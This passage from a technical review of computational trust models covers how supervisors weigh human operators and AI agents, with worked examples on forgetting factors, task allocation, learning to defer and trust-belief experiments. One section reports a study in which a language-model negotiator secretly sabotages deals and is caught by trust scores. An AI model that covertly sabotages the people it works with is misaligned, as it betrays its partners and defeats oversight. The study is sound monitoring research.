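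*An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) makes the same point about limited certainty. It gives the limit for a factor of 0.9 as eight observations, but its own formula gives ten. It also shows that fast forgetting can make trust change sharply. With a factor of 0.5, five successes in a row give a trust value of 0.75, and a single failure then lowers it to 0.50. Without forgetting, the same failure lowers it from 0.86 to 0.75.

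Their larger question is when forgetting helps at all. They model a party that moves at random between four hidden states, with success rates of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and calculate the prediction error for each discount factor. When the party had less than an even chance of staying in its current state, hardly forgetting at all gave the smallest error, because the long-run average predicted the next trial better than recent results did. Forgetting was also useless when the party never changed. It helped when states lasted a while but not forever, and for very stable parties the error depended heavily on the discount factor. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a rule of thumb from Buchegger and Le Boudec that sets the factor to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of trials over which behaviour stays the same, but the rule comes with no method for estimating m.

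A supervisor must also decide whether evidence should lose weight with each trial or with time. If it loses weight only when a new outcome arrives, the trust value of a party that is not in control does not change. The program in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* discounts past evidence after every game, even one that yields no new evidence, so an idle party's trust value drifts back towards 0.5. With a factor of 0.9, the value for an operator with one unit of positive evidence and four of negative would rise from 0.29 to 0.43 after 20 idle periods, without any evidence of better performance. This is sensible if 0.5 means "unknown", but a supervisor that treats 0.5 as average ability could hand control back to someone who was doing badly.

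### Letting the record set the window

Wang and colleagues object to fixed factors because somebody has to tune them by hand for each kind of party. Their alternative treats a party's history as a witness whose forecasts can be right or wrong. After each new batch of outcomes, the program calculates the history's error:

error = √((latest success rate − mean of the history's Beta curve)² + variance of that curve)

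Suppose the history has 8 successes and 2 failures, which gives a mean of 0.75. If the latest success rate is also 0.75, the error is 0.12, so the accuracy is 0.88. If the latest rate is 0.25, the accuracy falls to 0.49. The program accumulates these results into a trust value for the history itself, giving more weight to batches with more certain evidence, and multiplies the old evidence by that value. A consistent party therefore keeps a long record, and an erratic one loses it. (The printed algorithm swaps two terms, so that a poor match would give history more weight, but the text makes the intention clear.)

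They tested the method on ratings of five Amazon sellers, who had between 60 and 452 ratings each. The best fixed factor, 0.82, had an average error of 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.34 for the self-adjusting method. The gain is tiny and five sellers are not many, but the fixed factor had the advantage of being chosen with hindsight. In simulations, neither approach could predict a seller who alternated between good and bad service every two steps.

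Change detection shortens the window when recent outcomes no longer fit older ones. The method from Han and colleagues calculates an average for every possible window ending now. If the averages for a long window and a shorter one differ by more than their combined noise could explain, the method treats the excess as a sign that change has biased the longer window's average. It then chooses the window with the smallest sum of noise and apparent bias. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) uses wavelets, which separate signal from noise at several timescales, to reach optimal error rates without an explicit window.

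Change detection can produce false alarms. The operator in the ten-trial record succeeded on six of the first seven trials and none of the last three. If one shuffled those ten outcomes, three failures would land at the end only one time in 30. This is weaker evidence of a change than it looks if a program checked all nine places where it could cut the record, because a chance pattern could have appeared at any of them. And if the program does cut before the last three trials, the new trust value is based on only those three. When the log gives the date of a software update, the supervisor can cut the record at that point without a detector.

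A simpler option is to keep a fast estimate and a slow one and track the gap between them. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) models people's trust in a simulated search for survivors this way, comparing the recent rate of finding survivors with the long-run average. In a performance model, the gap reveals only large changes. If one estimate uses λ = 0.8 and the other λ = 0.98, and the drone classifier drops from 85% to 65%, the expected gap peaks at about 0.14. Before the drop, chance alone gives the gap a standard error of about 0.10.

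The weighted Beta rule for people's trust also reacts faster to decline if failures count for more than successes. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), with weights w₁ for successes and w₂ for failures, it is

T = (1 + w₁u) / (2 + w₁u + w₂v)

If successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 2, the trust value of a party with 20 successes falls below 0.5 after 11 straight failures. With equal weights it takes 21, and with the discounted Beta rule at λ = 0.8 it takes only four. Unequal weights also bias the estimate permanently, so a party that succeeds 80% of the time ends up with a trust value of 0.67. This bias may suit a belief model, but in a performance model it mixes up how often a party fails with how much failures matter.

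*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model* belongs to a literature on networked devices that has tried a similar asymmetry with windows.

A 2025 paper on the Internet of Things reviews a scheme in which the program uses a longer window while a device behaves well and a shorter one when it behaves badly. The shorter window reveals bad behaviour quickly. But when the program returns to the longer window, old failures can re-enter the count and lower trust just after the device has recovered, unless the program permanently deletes them.

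### Tests on real records

Few studies compare window lengths on the records of real operators or agents. One of the closest substitutes is a study by Han and colleagues, which used windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods to choose between forecasting models. The 64-week window did best on the share of machine-learning papers about deep learning, which drifted slowly over 200 weeks. The four-month window did best on apartment prices in Dubai, which moved more abruptly, and the longest window did worst. A self-adjusting window came close to the four-month window on prices, but its error on the papers was about 40% higher than that of the 64-week window.

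*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also found, when monitoring an image classifier, that short windows were better for abrupt changes and long ones for gradual changes. It used a window length of 60 as a compromise.

The most direct comparison on AI agents is in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, where language models negotiate repeatedly and one secretly tries to prevent a deal. The paper recalculates the Beta trust values from logged evidence with four discount factors. These values identified the saboteur in 86.5% of cases with a factor of 0.5, 89.8% with 0.7, 91.0% with 0.9 and 89.8% with no forgetting. For trust values that followed the exponential rule, factors of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 gave 85.0%, 88.0% and 92.2%. Slow forgetting was the most accurate, as one would expect when the saboteur has the same goal in every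 game. The test provides little evidence about parties whose ability changes, and because the negotiations were not rerun, it does not show how the agents would have behaved with different trust values.

Research on learning to defer, which trains a program to decide when to pass a case to an expert, has studied experts whose ability changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test in which experts drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) gives the program the time and the expert's history of correct answers. This improved team performance in image classification, chest X-ray diagnosis and hate speech detection over standard methods that treat the expert's ability as fixed. The result supports tracking an expert's recent record but doesn't establish how long that record should be. The expert's accuracy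 in these experiments depended only on the time step, whereas the effect of real fatigue may depend on how difficult the case is. A tired operator who makes mistakes only on hard cases could have a perfect recent record after a run of easy ones.

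## Trust in general and trust for a particular task

A party can also look more capable after a run of easy cases, even if its ability never changes. Suppose an operator and an automated agent each judge 100 areas in the drone task. The operator gets mostly hard areas, where the objects are camouflaged, and the agent gets mostly easy ones.

| | Easy areas | Hard areas | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|
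| Operator | 19 of 20 (95%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 71 of 100 (71%) |
| Agent | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |

The operator does better than the agent on both easy and hard areas but has a lower overall score, an example of Simpson's paradox. A supervisor that looked only at overall scores and gave all 200 areas to the agent could expect 140 correct answers. The operator and agent together got 153 right, and the operator alone could have expected 160.

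A longer record in the same proportions, such as 1,000 areas each, would only make the supervisor more certain of the wrong ranking.

In van Maanen's experiment, the participant and the classifier both judged every area, so their success rates were based on the same cases. When only the party in control produces outcomes, comparing success rates can mislead, because supervisors often have good reason to send the two parties different cases. If a hospital lets software clear the obvious X-rays and passes the rest to a radiologist, the radiologist's success rate will fall even though the radiologist's skill hasn't changed.

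The simplest fix is to keep a separate trust value for each type of case and weight the values by the expected mix of cases. With equal numbers of easy and hard areas, the operator would score 80% and the agent 70%. But splitting the record leaves less evidence for each value. The operator leads by 15 percentage points on hard areas, but the agent has judged only 20 of them, so the standard error of that gap is about 12 points. Splitting again, for instance by day and night, would leave even less evidence for each value, and a new type of case has no record.

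### Capabilities and requirements

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses evidence from one task to estimate trust for another by placing tasks and parties on the same scales. The model is bidirectional because it can represent either a person's trust in a robot or a robot's trust in a person.

Each scale represents a capability and runs from 0 to 1. *Heterogeneous human–robot task allocation based on artificial trust* (Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of sorting items, which takes classification (telling what an item is) and manipulation (moving it to the right place). A party has a level on each scale, and a task has a minimum requirement on each. Sorting a heavy, distinctive-looking item might require 0.2 in classification and 0.8 in manipulation.

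For a party with capability c and a task with requirement r, the chance of success on one scale is

[1 / (1 + exp(β(r − c)))]^ζ

The more capability exceeds the requirement on a scale, the higher the chance of success on that scale. The positive parameter β sets how steeply the chance rises, and a second positive parameter, ζ, adjusts the shape of the curve. Assuming the capabilities are independent, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances on all the scales. Ali and colleagues advise merging scales whose capabilities are not independent, such as sensing and identification.

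Whoever is doing the judging does not know c, so the model replaces it with a belief: c lies somewhere between a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u, with every value in between equally likely. Trust is the average chance of success over that range. When the judge is a robot, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make the curve infinitely steep, so that a party succeeds whenever its capability meets the requirement. Trust on one scale is then the share of the range that lies above the requirement:

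T = (u − r) / (u − ℓ)

It is 1 if the requirement is at or below ℓ, and 0 if it is at or above u.

A new party starts with bounds of 0 and 1. A success inside the range raises the lower bound to the task's level, and a failure inside the range lowers the upper bound to that level. The table shows how the bounds change for an operator over six tasks on a single scale.

| Outcome | Range | Trust at 0.3 | Trust at 0.5 | Trust at 0.7 |
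|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Succeeds at 0.4 | 0.4 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Fails at 0.8 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fails at 0.9 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Succeeds at 0.2 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fails at 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Fails at 0.3 again | 0.3 only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The model handles the mix of cases by leaving trust unchanged after the failure at 0.9 and the success at 0.2. An operator therefore loses no trust by failing a task that already looked too difficult, and an agent cannot build trust by repeating trivial work.

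When the operator first fails unexpectedly at 0.3, the lower bound drops to 0.3, so the trust value for another task at exactly that level is still 1. A second failure lowers the upper bound to 0.3 as well. These two accidental failures override the earlier success at 0.4, and the trust value for any task harder than 0.3 is now 0. For robots with long records, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues offer a steadier method that groups past tasks by their requirements, calculates the success rate in each group, and picks the bounds whose trust values best fit those rates. One accidental failure among many successes then has little effect.

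Ali and colleagues acknowledge that when a task needs several capabilities, a failure does not reveal which one was lacking, unless the outcomes of other tasks help to narrow it down. For example, if an operator mislabels an item that is light but hard to recognise, the step-by-step update also treats the failure as evidence about lifting, and can reduce the lower bound for manipulation to whatever that light item required.

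Someone also has to specify what each task requires. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues asked 284 people online to rate how much sensing and processing an automated car would need for each of four driving tasks. The participants watched short videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, then rated their trust in it to do the fourth. The model predicted these trust ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for a model that estimated the similarity of tasks from their verbal descriptions and 0.280 for one that did not distinguish between tasks. This tests the model as a belief model, since the ratings measured people's opinions of the car and not how well it drove.

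A performance model has the original problem again if a task's requirement is wrong. If the supervisor rates the requirement of a camouflaged area at 0.4 when it should be 0.8, the model will count the operator's failures there as failures at moderately demanding work.

### Ali and colleagues' allocation method

High trust in a party is not always a reason to give it the task, because one party may cost more to use than the other. In Ali, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2021), in *Using Trust for Heterogeneous Human-Robot Team Task Allocation*, a preprint, the capability model became part of a method for dividing work between a human and a robot. The robot acts as supervisor. For each task that arrives, it calculates an expected profit for each party:

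expected profit = T × (reward for success − cost) + (1 − T) × (reward for failure − cost)

The reward for failure can be negative, which makes it a penalty. If it is zero, the formula becomes T × reward − cost. The party with the higher result gets the task, and the robot updates its bounds on the human's capabilities each time the human finishes a task. The method treats the robot's own capabilities as exactly known.

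The preprint set out the method, and the 2022 article in *Scientific Reports* simulated it. The simulated human had capabilities of 0.55 and 0.75 on two unnamed scales, and the robot had 0.70 and 0.40. Each task's reward was half the sum of its two requirements. The simulation set the cost of using the human at a third of that sum and the cost of using the robot at an eighth, and it did not penalize failure.

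With these figures, a task requiring 0.5 and 0.7 is worth 0.60. The human can do it at a cost of 0.40, for a profit of 0.20, while the robot would fail and lose 0.15, so the human gets the task. Both can do a task requiring 0.5 and 0.3, and the robot gets it because its cost is lower. Neither can do a task requiring 0.8 on both scales, so the robot gets it because its failure costs 0.20, while the human's would cost 0.53.

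Because the reward and both costs are proportional to the same sum, the human gets a task only if trust in the human exceeds trust in the robot by more than 5/12, or about 0.42. This makes it hard for an unknown human to get a first task. If the human's two capabilities are known only to lie between 0 and 1, trust in the human for a task requiring 0.3 of the first and 0.5 of the second is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which is below the margin. The robot therefore keeps the task, even though its second capability is only 0.40 and the human could do the work easily.

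Ali and colleagues ran ten simulations of 500 tasks each, with easy tasks more common than hard ones. They compared the trust method with random allocation and with a rule from Tsarouchi and colleagues, which gives each task to the cheapest party able to do it and drops any task that neither can do. In the first comparison, the programs were given the human's capabilities. In the second, the trust method had to learn them from scratch, while Tsarouchi's rule used estimates that were 0.1 too high on both scales. The figures are medians, in percent. Reward is the team's profit as a share of what it would have earned if every task had succeeded.

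| Method | Team success | Human success | Robot success | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust method, capabilities known | 80 | 96 | 74 | 47 |
| Random allocation | 66 | 74 | 58 | 10 |
| Tsarouchi's rule, capabilities known | 79 | 72 | 83 | 38 |
| Trust method, learning from nothing | 77 | 95 | 72 | 41 |
| Tsarouchi's rule, human overrated | 79 | 67 | 88 | 38 |

The method was expected to beat random allocation. Its team success did not differ statistically significantly from that of Tsarouchi's rule with known capabilities, and its higher reward is due in large part to how Ali and colleagues scored dropped tasks. They counted each one as a failure, attributed it to the human or the robot at random, and charged the team that party's cost. A real team would presumably save money by dropping a hopeless task.

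When the trust method had to learn, it earned more reward than Tsarouchi's rule but completed significantly fewer tasks (77% against 79%). The extra failures came early, when the robot kept tasks that only the human could do. In this comparison, Tsarouchi's rule overrated the human. When it instead underrated the human by 0.1, it dropped tasks that the human could have done, and its team success fell below that of the trust method.

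The simulation also reproduces the mix-of-cases problem. With capabilities known, the human's success rate was 96% and the robot's 74% under the trust method, compared with 72% and 83% under Tsarouchi's rule. Their abilities were the same under both methods, but the trust method gave the robot most of the impossible tasks, while Tsarouchi's rule divided them between the two. A supervisor that relied on overall success rates would therefore prefer the human under the trust method and the robot under Tsarouchi's rule.

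The estimates improved fairly quickly. On the first scale, the two bounds' distances from the human's true capability added up to 0.57 after five tasks, 0.25 after ten and 0.14 after 20. But the simulation suited the method, because outcomes followed the same kind of curve that the trust model assumes and luck mattered only near the limit of a party's ability. On a single scale, a task 0.1 below the limit succeeded more than 99% of the time. Real operators have lapses on easy work, and Ali and colleagues warn that an early lapse could push the bounds too low. The robot would then stop giving the human such tasks and would never collect the evidence needed to correct them. The human's abilities also stayed fixed, so the simulation didn't test how the method handles fatigue or learning.

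### Can they do it, and will they?

An operator who can do a task may still choose not to. Ali and colleagues leave this possibility out. Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman of Delft University of Technology include it in *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, which treats a person's trustworthiness as a combination of whether they can do a task and whether they will.

Beliefs about a person can be combined in several ways. *Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) uses a weighted sum of an agent's beliefs about a person's ability, benevolence and integrity, for a given task in a given environment. In a sum, a high value for one factor can make up for a low value for another, which is wrong when success requires both factors. If an operator takes up a kind of task 20% of the time and succeeds at 90% of the tasks taken up, the chance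 that the work gets done is 18%, whereas averaging the two figures would give 55%.

The same paper describes a car in which the human drives according to an agent's instructions until the agent detects danger and takes over. To decide when to take over, the agent must judge whether the driver will follow an instruction, which may depend on whether the driver trusts the agent. So the agent must estimate how much the driver trusts it, and base its own trust in the driver partly on that estimate.

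Willingness can vary from task to task, just as ability does. Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Trust in Mutually Adaptive Human-Machine Teams*, point out that people may pick a task because it is close by, they have seen it before, or they like it better than the alternative. How often someone refuses therefore also depends on which tasks they are offered. In a rescue, someone who keeps declining to help distant victims may be entirely willing to help near ones. Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker (2022), in *Assessing Artificial Trust in Human-Agent Teams*, include perceived costs and benefits among the observable signs that an agent could use to predict willingness and competence.

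*Communicating Trust-based Beliefs and Decisions in Human-AI Teams using Visual Summaries* (Marossi, 2024), a student project at Delft, implemented these ideas in a working program. People searched a simulated disaster area with an artificial agent called RescueBot, which kept separate competence and willingness scores for searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims. The scores started at 0 and could range from −1 to 1. Each relevant action changed them by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, depending on its importance. Ignoring a request to help with an obstacle lowered only willingness. Promising to come and not arriving lowered both scores, as did lying about where a victim was, although lying is weak evidence of a lack of skill.

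These scores affected what the agent did. If a person announced that a room was empty but the agent's trust in them was too low, it treated the room as unsearched. Marossi averaged competence and willingness into an overall score, but for decisions like this one the agent compared each with a separate threshold, so high competence could not make up for low willingness. The agent also kept a confidence value, which rose when its recent trust scores moved steadily in one direction and fell when they fluctuated. When confidence was low, the agent usually skipped the threshold check and accepted the person's claim.

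In the 40-participant experiment, showing people a visual summary, with explanations, of how much the agent trusted them increased their trust in the agent and their satisfaction. Communicating the trust scores could have had this effect whether or not the scores predicted anyone's behaviour.

Centeio Jorge, de Visser and colleagues designed a larger test of willingness itself, set in the same kind of rescue. In the baseline condition, the agent assumes that the person is equally willing to do every task. In the second, it works out which tasks the person prefers, leaves those to them and takes the ones the person likes least. In the third, it also shows the person a summary of the plan before the first mission. Each participant plays two missions, the first lasting about ten minutes, and can correct the agent's estimates of their willingness between missions. The measures include completed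 tasks, times, trust and satisfaction. *Data underlying the study on the effects of task allocation* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2025) provides data from a study on this question.

The 2024 paper argues that such models have no ground truth, and that researchers should judge them by team performance, satisfaction and trust. But a program can compare its ability estimates with later successes and its willingness estimates with later refusals. A team might also do better in the second condition simply because people get tasks they like, even if the agent's estimates of their trustworthiness are poor.

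Measuring people in this way may also change them. *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, Centeio Jorge's 2026 dissertation, includes the proposition that an agent's trust in a human affects the human's trust in the agent. In an earlier Delft experiment, people became less willing to collaborate after the machine malfunctioned. If an operator refuses because the agent made mistakes, a willingness score calculated by attributing those refusals to the operator will be out of date as soon as someone fixes the agent.

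### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a program to pass some cases to an expert. It uses the content of each case, such as the pixels of an X-ray, instead of ratings for requirements and capabilities. It grew out of work on classifiers that can refuse to answer, which C. K. Chow described in 1957.

For each case, the program compares the chance that its own best answer is right with the chance that the expert would be right. It defers if the expert's chance is at least as high. If the program gives its best diagnosis of one X-ray a 0.60 chance of being right and the radiologist a 0.80 chance, it defers. On another image, where the figures are 0.97 and 0.90, it answers. The radiologist and their record are the same in both cases, so a supervisor with one trust value for each party would have made the same choice both times.

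*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* explains the standard way of training such a program. The program has one output for each possible answer and one more for deferring. For each training case, the training procedure raises the output for the correct answer, and if the expert also got the case right, it raises the output for deferring too. On a new case, the program chooses the option with the highest output. If that option is to defer, the expert decides.

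This method needs far more data than a history score, which can start from ten outcomes marked right or wrong. For each training case, the program needs the content, the correct answer and the expert's answer. It needs the expert's answers even to cases it will later handle itself, because it can't otherwise learn how well the expert does on them. The paper's image-recognition experiment used 50,000 pictures. Few operators would label that many, and the paper used simulated experts whose accuracy varied like that of three real annotators. The method also works only when a computer can read the case before anyone starts on it, which is possible with an X-ray but not with an emergency that is still unfolding.

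*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) explains that even a perfect classifier should sometimes defer to a human, because the human may have information the classifier lacks. For example, a radiologist who has spoken to the patient can be more accurate than the best possible reading of the image alone.

In the drift paper, accuracy rose when a program that already used the content of a case also used the expert's timing and record. Standard learning to defer, which ignored time, reached accuracies of 90.4%, 91.5% and 93.9% with the three simulated annotators. A version that also received the expert's latest known result reached 93.7%, 93.7% and 94.8%. When the experimenters replayed 200 answers from each of the real annotators, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. The replay matters because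 the real annotators, unlike the simulated ones, found some pictures harder than others.

On chest X-rays, the chance that the team would score an image with a given finding above one without it rose from 0.792 to 0.836 for a general group of simulated radiologists and from 0.774 to 0.806 for an emergency group. The experimenters had exaggerated the radiologists' drift over the week to make the methods easier to tell apart, so gains in a real hospital would probably be smaller. On hate speech, accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points.

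Most of the improvement came from what the program had learned from the training data about when each annotator tended to make mistakes. The annotators kept to these patterns, so without feedback on the expert's answers, the program's accuracy on the pictures fell by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when an annotator departed from the pattern, adding 0.58 points during an unexpected 15-point drop in one annotator's accuracy. A recent record is therefore most useful when a supervisor's other information about the operator is out of date.

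The program gets the expert's results only on cases that it defers, so it has the same problem as Ali and colleagues' method. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect that the radiologist has recovered. The paper suggests deferring occasionally to check. Each check risks a worse answer on a real case, so a supervisor would do better to use cases where a mistake would do little harm.

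Even an ideal supervisor, which picks the correct answer whenever either party has it, fails when neither does. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) demonstrates this with a human and a machine that each see only part of the information. The same can happen in the drone task. Suppose an area contains one tank and two civilians, and the classifier can recognise only vehicles while the operator can make out only people. The classifier counts +2 and answers "attack", and the operator counts −2 and answers "help". The true total is zero, so the correct decision is to leave the area alone. The supervisor could reach that decision by adding the two counts, but not by choosing between the two answers, whatever trust values it used.

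## Predicting whom a person will trust

An operator decides who is in control based on beliefs about the human and the machine, right or wrong. A program that predicts this decision has to model those beliefs, including the mistaken ones, so researchers score the model against people's ratings or choices rather than the machine's later success rate.

### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

Much of this research goes back to an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Trust, control strategies and allocation of function in human-machine systems*, Lee and Moray (1992) had people run two pumps and a heater, each of which could be controlled automatically or manually. A pump failed on a single trial one day and on every trial another day. Participants rated their trust in the plant on a ten-point scale. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), trust rose gradually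 while the pump was reliable and dropped sharply after trials 26 and 40 of 60.

Lee and Moray modelled these ratings with a time-series equation, which Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024), in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, give as

T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

Here T is trust, P is the plant's performance, F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random variation. The other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the ratings.

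In this equation, a fault continues to affect trust on later trials. Suppose φ₁ is 0.6, φ₃ is 0, and a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points. After a single fault, trust is still 1.2 points lower one trial later, 0.7 two trials later, and 0.4 three trials later. If the pump fails on every trial, the effects add up, and trust eventually settles 5 points lower.

The exponential rule is a special case of this equation, with φ₁ = λ, A₁ = 1 − λ and no delayed effects, fault terms or random variation. The fault terms allow trust to fall even when output stays high, for example when the operator has taken over a broken pump and kept the plant running.

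Dekarske and colleagues note that the ratings may be biased. The instructions told participants to assess the plant's predictability and dependability as well as their faith and trust in it, which may have led them to tie trust closely to performance.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Whether an operator uses automation depends on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in their own manual control. An operator whose trust in an automatic pump is 6 out of 10 may switch it on if their self-confidence is 4, and leave it off if their self-confidence is 8. In *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) summarise Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people often forgo automation when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in it.

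Lee's 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which shares its title with the 1994 paper, describes four experiments with the plant. In the second, a time-series model combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias, meaning a lasting preference for manual or automatic control. The model explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. A third experiment replicated the result with different faults, and the biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

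These are strong results, but variance explained measures how well the model fits the data, not how often it would predict future choices correctly. The model also used the operators' own ratings of trust and self-confidence. A supervisor without those ratings would have to estimate them and could predict choices much less accurately.

According to van Maanen, later work added a threshold, so that operators switch between manual and automatic control only when the difference between trust and self-confidence is large enough. With a threshold of 1 point, an operator with a trust of 6.5 and a self-confidence of 6 would keep whichever type of control was already in use. A belief model therefore needs the current type of control as an input, as well as the two ratings. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) likewise treat reliance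 as a series of decisions, over which the operator's preference for automatic or manual control evolves.

Trust seems to affect task allocation less when the partner is a person. The first of two process-control experiments in *The dynamics of trust* found the same kind of relationship between the two for human partners as for automation, but a weaker one. A model fitted to people's use of machines might therefore overestimate how readily they would stop relying on a colleague after a mistake.

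The evidence for combining trust with self-confidence is also fairly limited. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) attributes it to a small body of research on automation that people can turn on and off. That research suggests that the automation's accuracy and the difficulty of the task do not affect whether people use it, whereas both affect how much people depend on automation that is always present.

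### How people misjudge themselves and the machine

A longer version of van Maanen's guessing game tested how accurately people judged their own performance and that of a decision aid. In two blocks of 100 trials, 79 students predicted the next number in a sequence that repeated 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. The experimenters changed 10% of the numbers at random so that nobody could learn the pattern perfectly. After each block, the students estimated how often they and the aid had been right.

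Forty students made their own prediction before seeing the aid's. On average, they put their own success rate at 48.5% and the aid's at 63%. Both estimates were too low, by about 4 percentage points for themselves and 7 for the aid, although the cover story gave the software's accuracy as about 70%, which was its actual average.

In the first block, the students underestimated themselves by 5 points and the aid by 7. In the second, they underestimated the aid by 8 points, while their error about themselves was no longer statistically significant. Van Maanen concludes that with practice people underestimate themselves less, but still underestimate the aid as much. However, the students' underestimation of themselves averaged 4 points over the two blocks, which implies that it fell only from 5 points to about 3, and van Maanen does not report a statistical test of that change.

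Because reliance depends on the comparison, the difference between the two errors matters more than either error alone. In the first block, the errors nearly cancelled out, so the students underestimated the aid's lead by only about 2 points. By the second block, they judged their own performance more accurately but underestimated the aid's lead by about 5 points.

One possible reason is that people explain their own errors and an aid's differently. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated temporary causes at 0.41 for their own errors and 0.05 for the aid's. They also considered their own errors more uncontrollable than the aid's. An operator who blames their own mistake on a lapse of attention and the machine's on a permanent defect will expect only the machine to err again.

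Even an exact model of these beliefs would not have been enough to predict what the students did. When their own prediction differed from the aid's, they followed the aid 52% of the time, although they thought it was 14.5 points more reliable than they were. Van Maanen takes this as evidence of under-reliance. The size of the shortfall depends on how people turn beliefs into choices. If the students had followed each prediction in proportion to the perceived success rate of its source, they would have chosen the aid's 57% of the time, close to the actual 52%. If each student had always followed whichever source they rated higher, the aid's share would have depended on how many students rated it above themselves.

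Two other beliefs helped explain the choices. Students relied on themselves more when they found their own reasoning easier to understand than the aid's, and less when they felt more responsible for the result. These beliefs and the difference in perceived reliability together explained 38% of the variance in reliance. Each belief mattered about as much as the difference in reliability, so a belief model that tracks only successes and failures omits important influences on reliance.

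### When trust in one party depends on its rivals

In the models so far, a classifier's success raises trust in it by the same amount however well the alternatives are doing. The relative trust model, which Mark Hoogendoorn and colleagues proposed in 2008, drops this assumption. For example, a correct answer from a classifier may raise an operator's trust in it less if a colleague has been consistently right.

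The model keeps two values for each party, one for accumulated positive trust and one for accumulated distrust. Total trust is the first minus the second. After a fully positive experience, positive trust T⁺ changes at the rate

β[η(1 − T⁺) + (1 − η)(T⁺/M − 1)T⁺(1 − T⁺)]

where M is the average positive trust across all the parties, including this one. The parameter β sets how strongly the person reacts to each experience. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, sets how far they judge each party on its own record. At η = 1, rivals make no difference.

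Suppose β and η are both 0.5, and positive trust in the classifier is 0.4. If positive trust in each of its two rivals is 0.2, a correct answer from the classifier raises its positive trust at a rate of 0.18. If positive trust in each rival is 0.8, the rate is only 0.13. At η = 0, a correct answer would lower trust in a party that was trusted less than its rivals. That would be absurd in a model of performance, but a model of people's beliefs might have to include it if people really react that way.

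Van Maanen and his co-authors tested the model in the drone experiment, where 18 participants classified 98 areas per session and chose each time whether to rely on themselves, their colleague or the classifier. For each person, a program found the parameter values that best matched the choices in one session, then used them to predict the choices in another. The model always predicted that the person would rely on the party with the highest trust value. The researchers compared it with an independent model, a version of the exponential rule that updates each party's trust without regard to the others.

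The relative model predicted 80% of the choices correctly and the independent model 72%, a difference of about eight choices per session. The analysis excluded one participant because of a recording error, and also excluded three outlying results. Fitting and testing the models on different sessions was a sensible precaution, because the relative model has three adjustable parameters and the independent model has one, so testing them on the same choices used to fit them would have favored the relative model.

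The 80% measures how accurately the model predicted people's choices, not how often the trust values identified the best source or how often following them would produce a correct classification. If a participant relied on themselves for all 98 areas even though the classifier did better, a perfect belief model would predict every choice, and a supervisor that acted on those predictions would repeat all the participant's mistakes.

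### Is the comparison sound?

The eight-point advantage is hard to interpret because of the sign problem in the thesis. As listed, the code for the independent model raises trust after errors, while the code for the relative model has the right sign. Unless code omitted from the thesis reverses the penalties first, the independent model predicted that people would rely on whichever party had recently done worst.

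The fitting procedure could explain how a model with its sign reversed reached 72% accuracy, when random guessing among three parties would get 33%. If the procedure set λ to 1, trust values would never change, and the program would predict the same party on every trial. That prediction would usually be right for anyone who mostly relied on one source. The validation study does not report the accuracy of such a constant guess, so it is unclear how much the parties' successes and failures contributed to either model's accuracy.

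The code has two smaller problems. It lets existing distrust fade after a fully positive experience, while the printed equations leave it unchanged, so the 80% comes from a slightly different model from the printed one. It also counts a prediction as correct if the participant relied on nobody, which would raise both scores.

The 80% is still a useful result for the relative model as the researchers programmed it, but its lead over the independent model is not good evidence that people judge each party against its rivals. Testing that would require rerunning the comparison with the sign corrected and the constant guess included.

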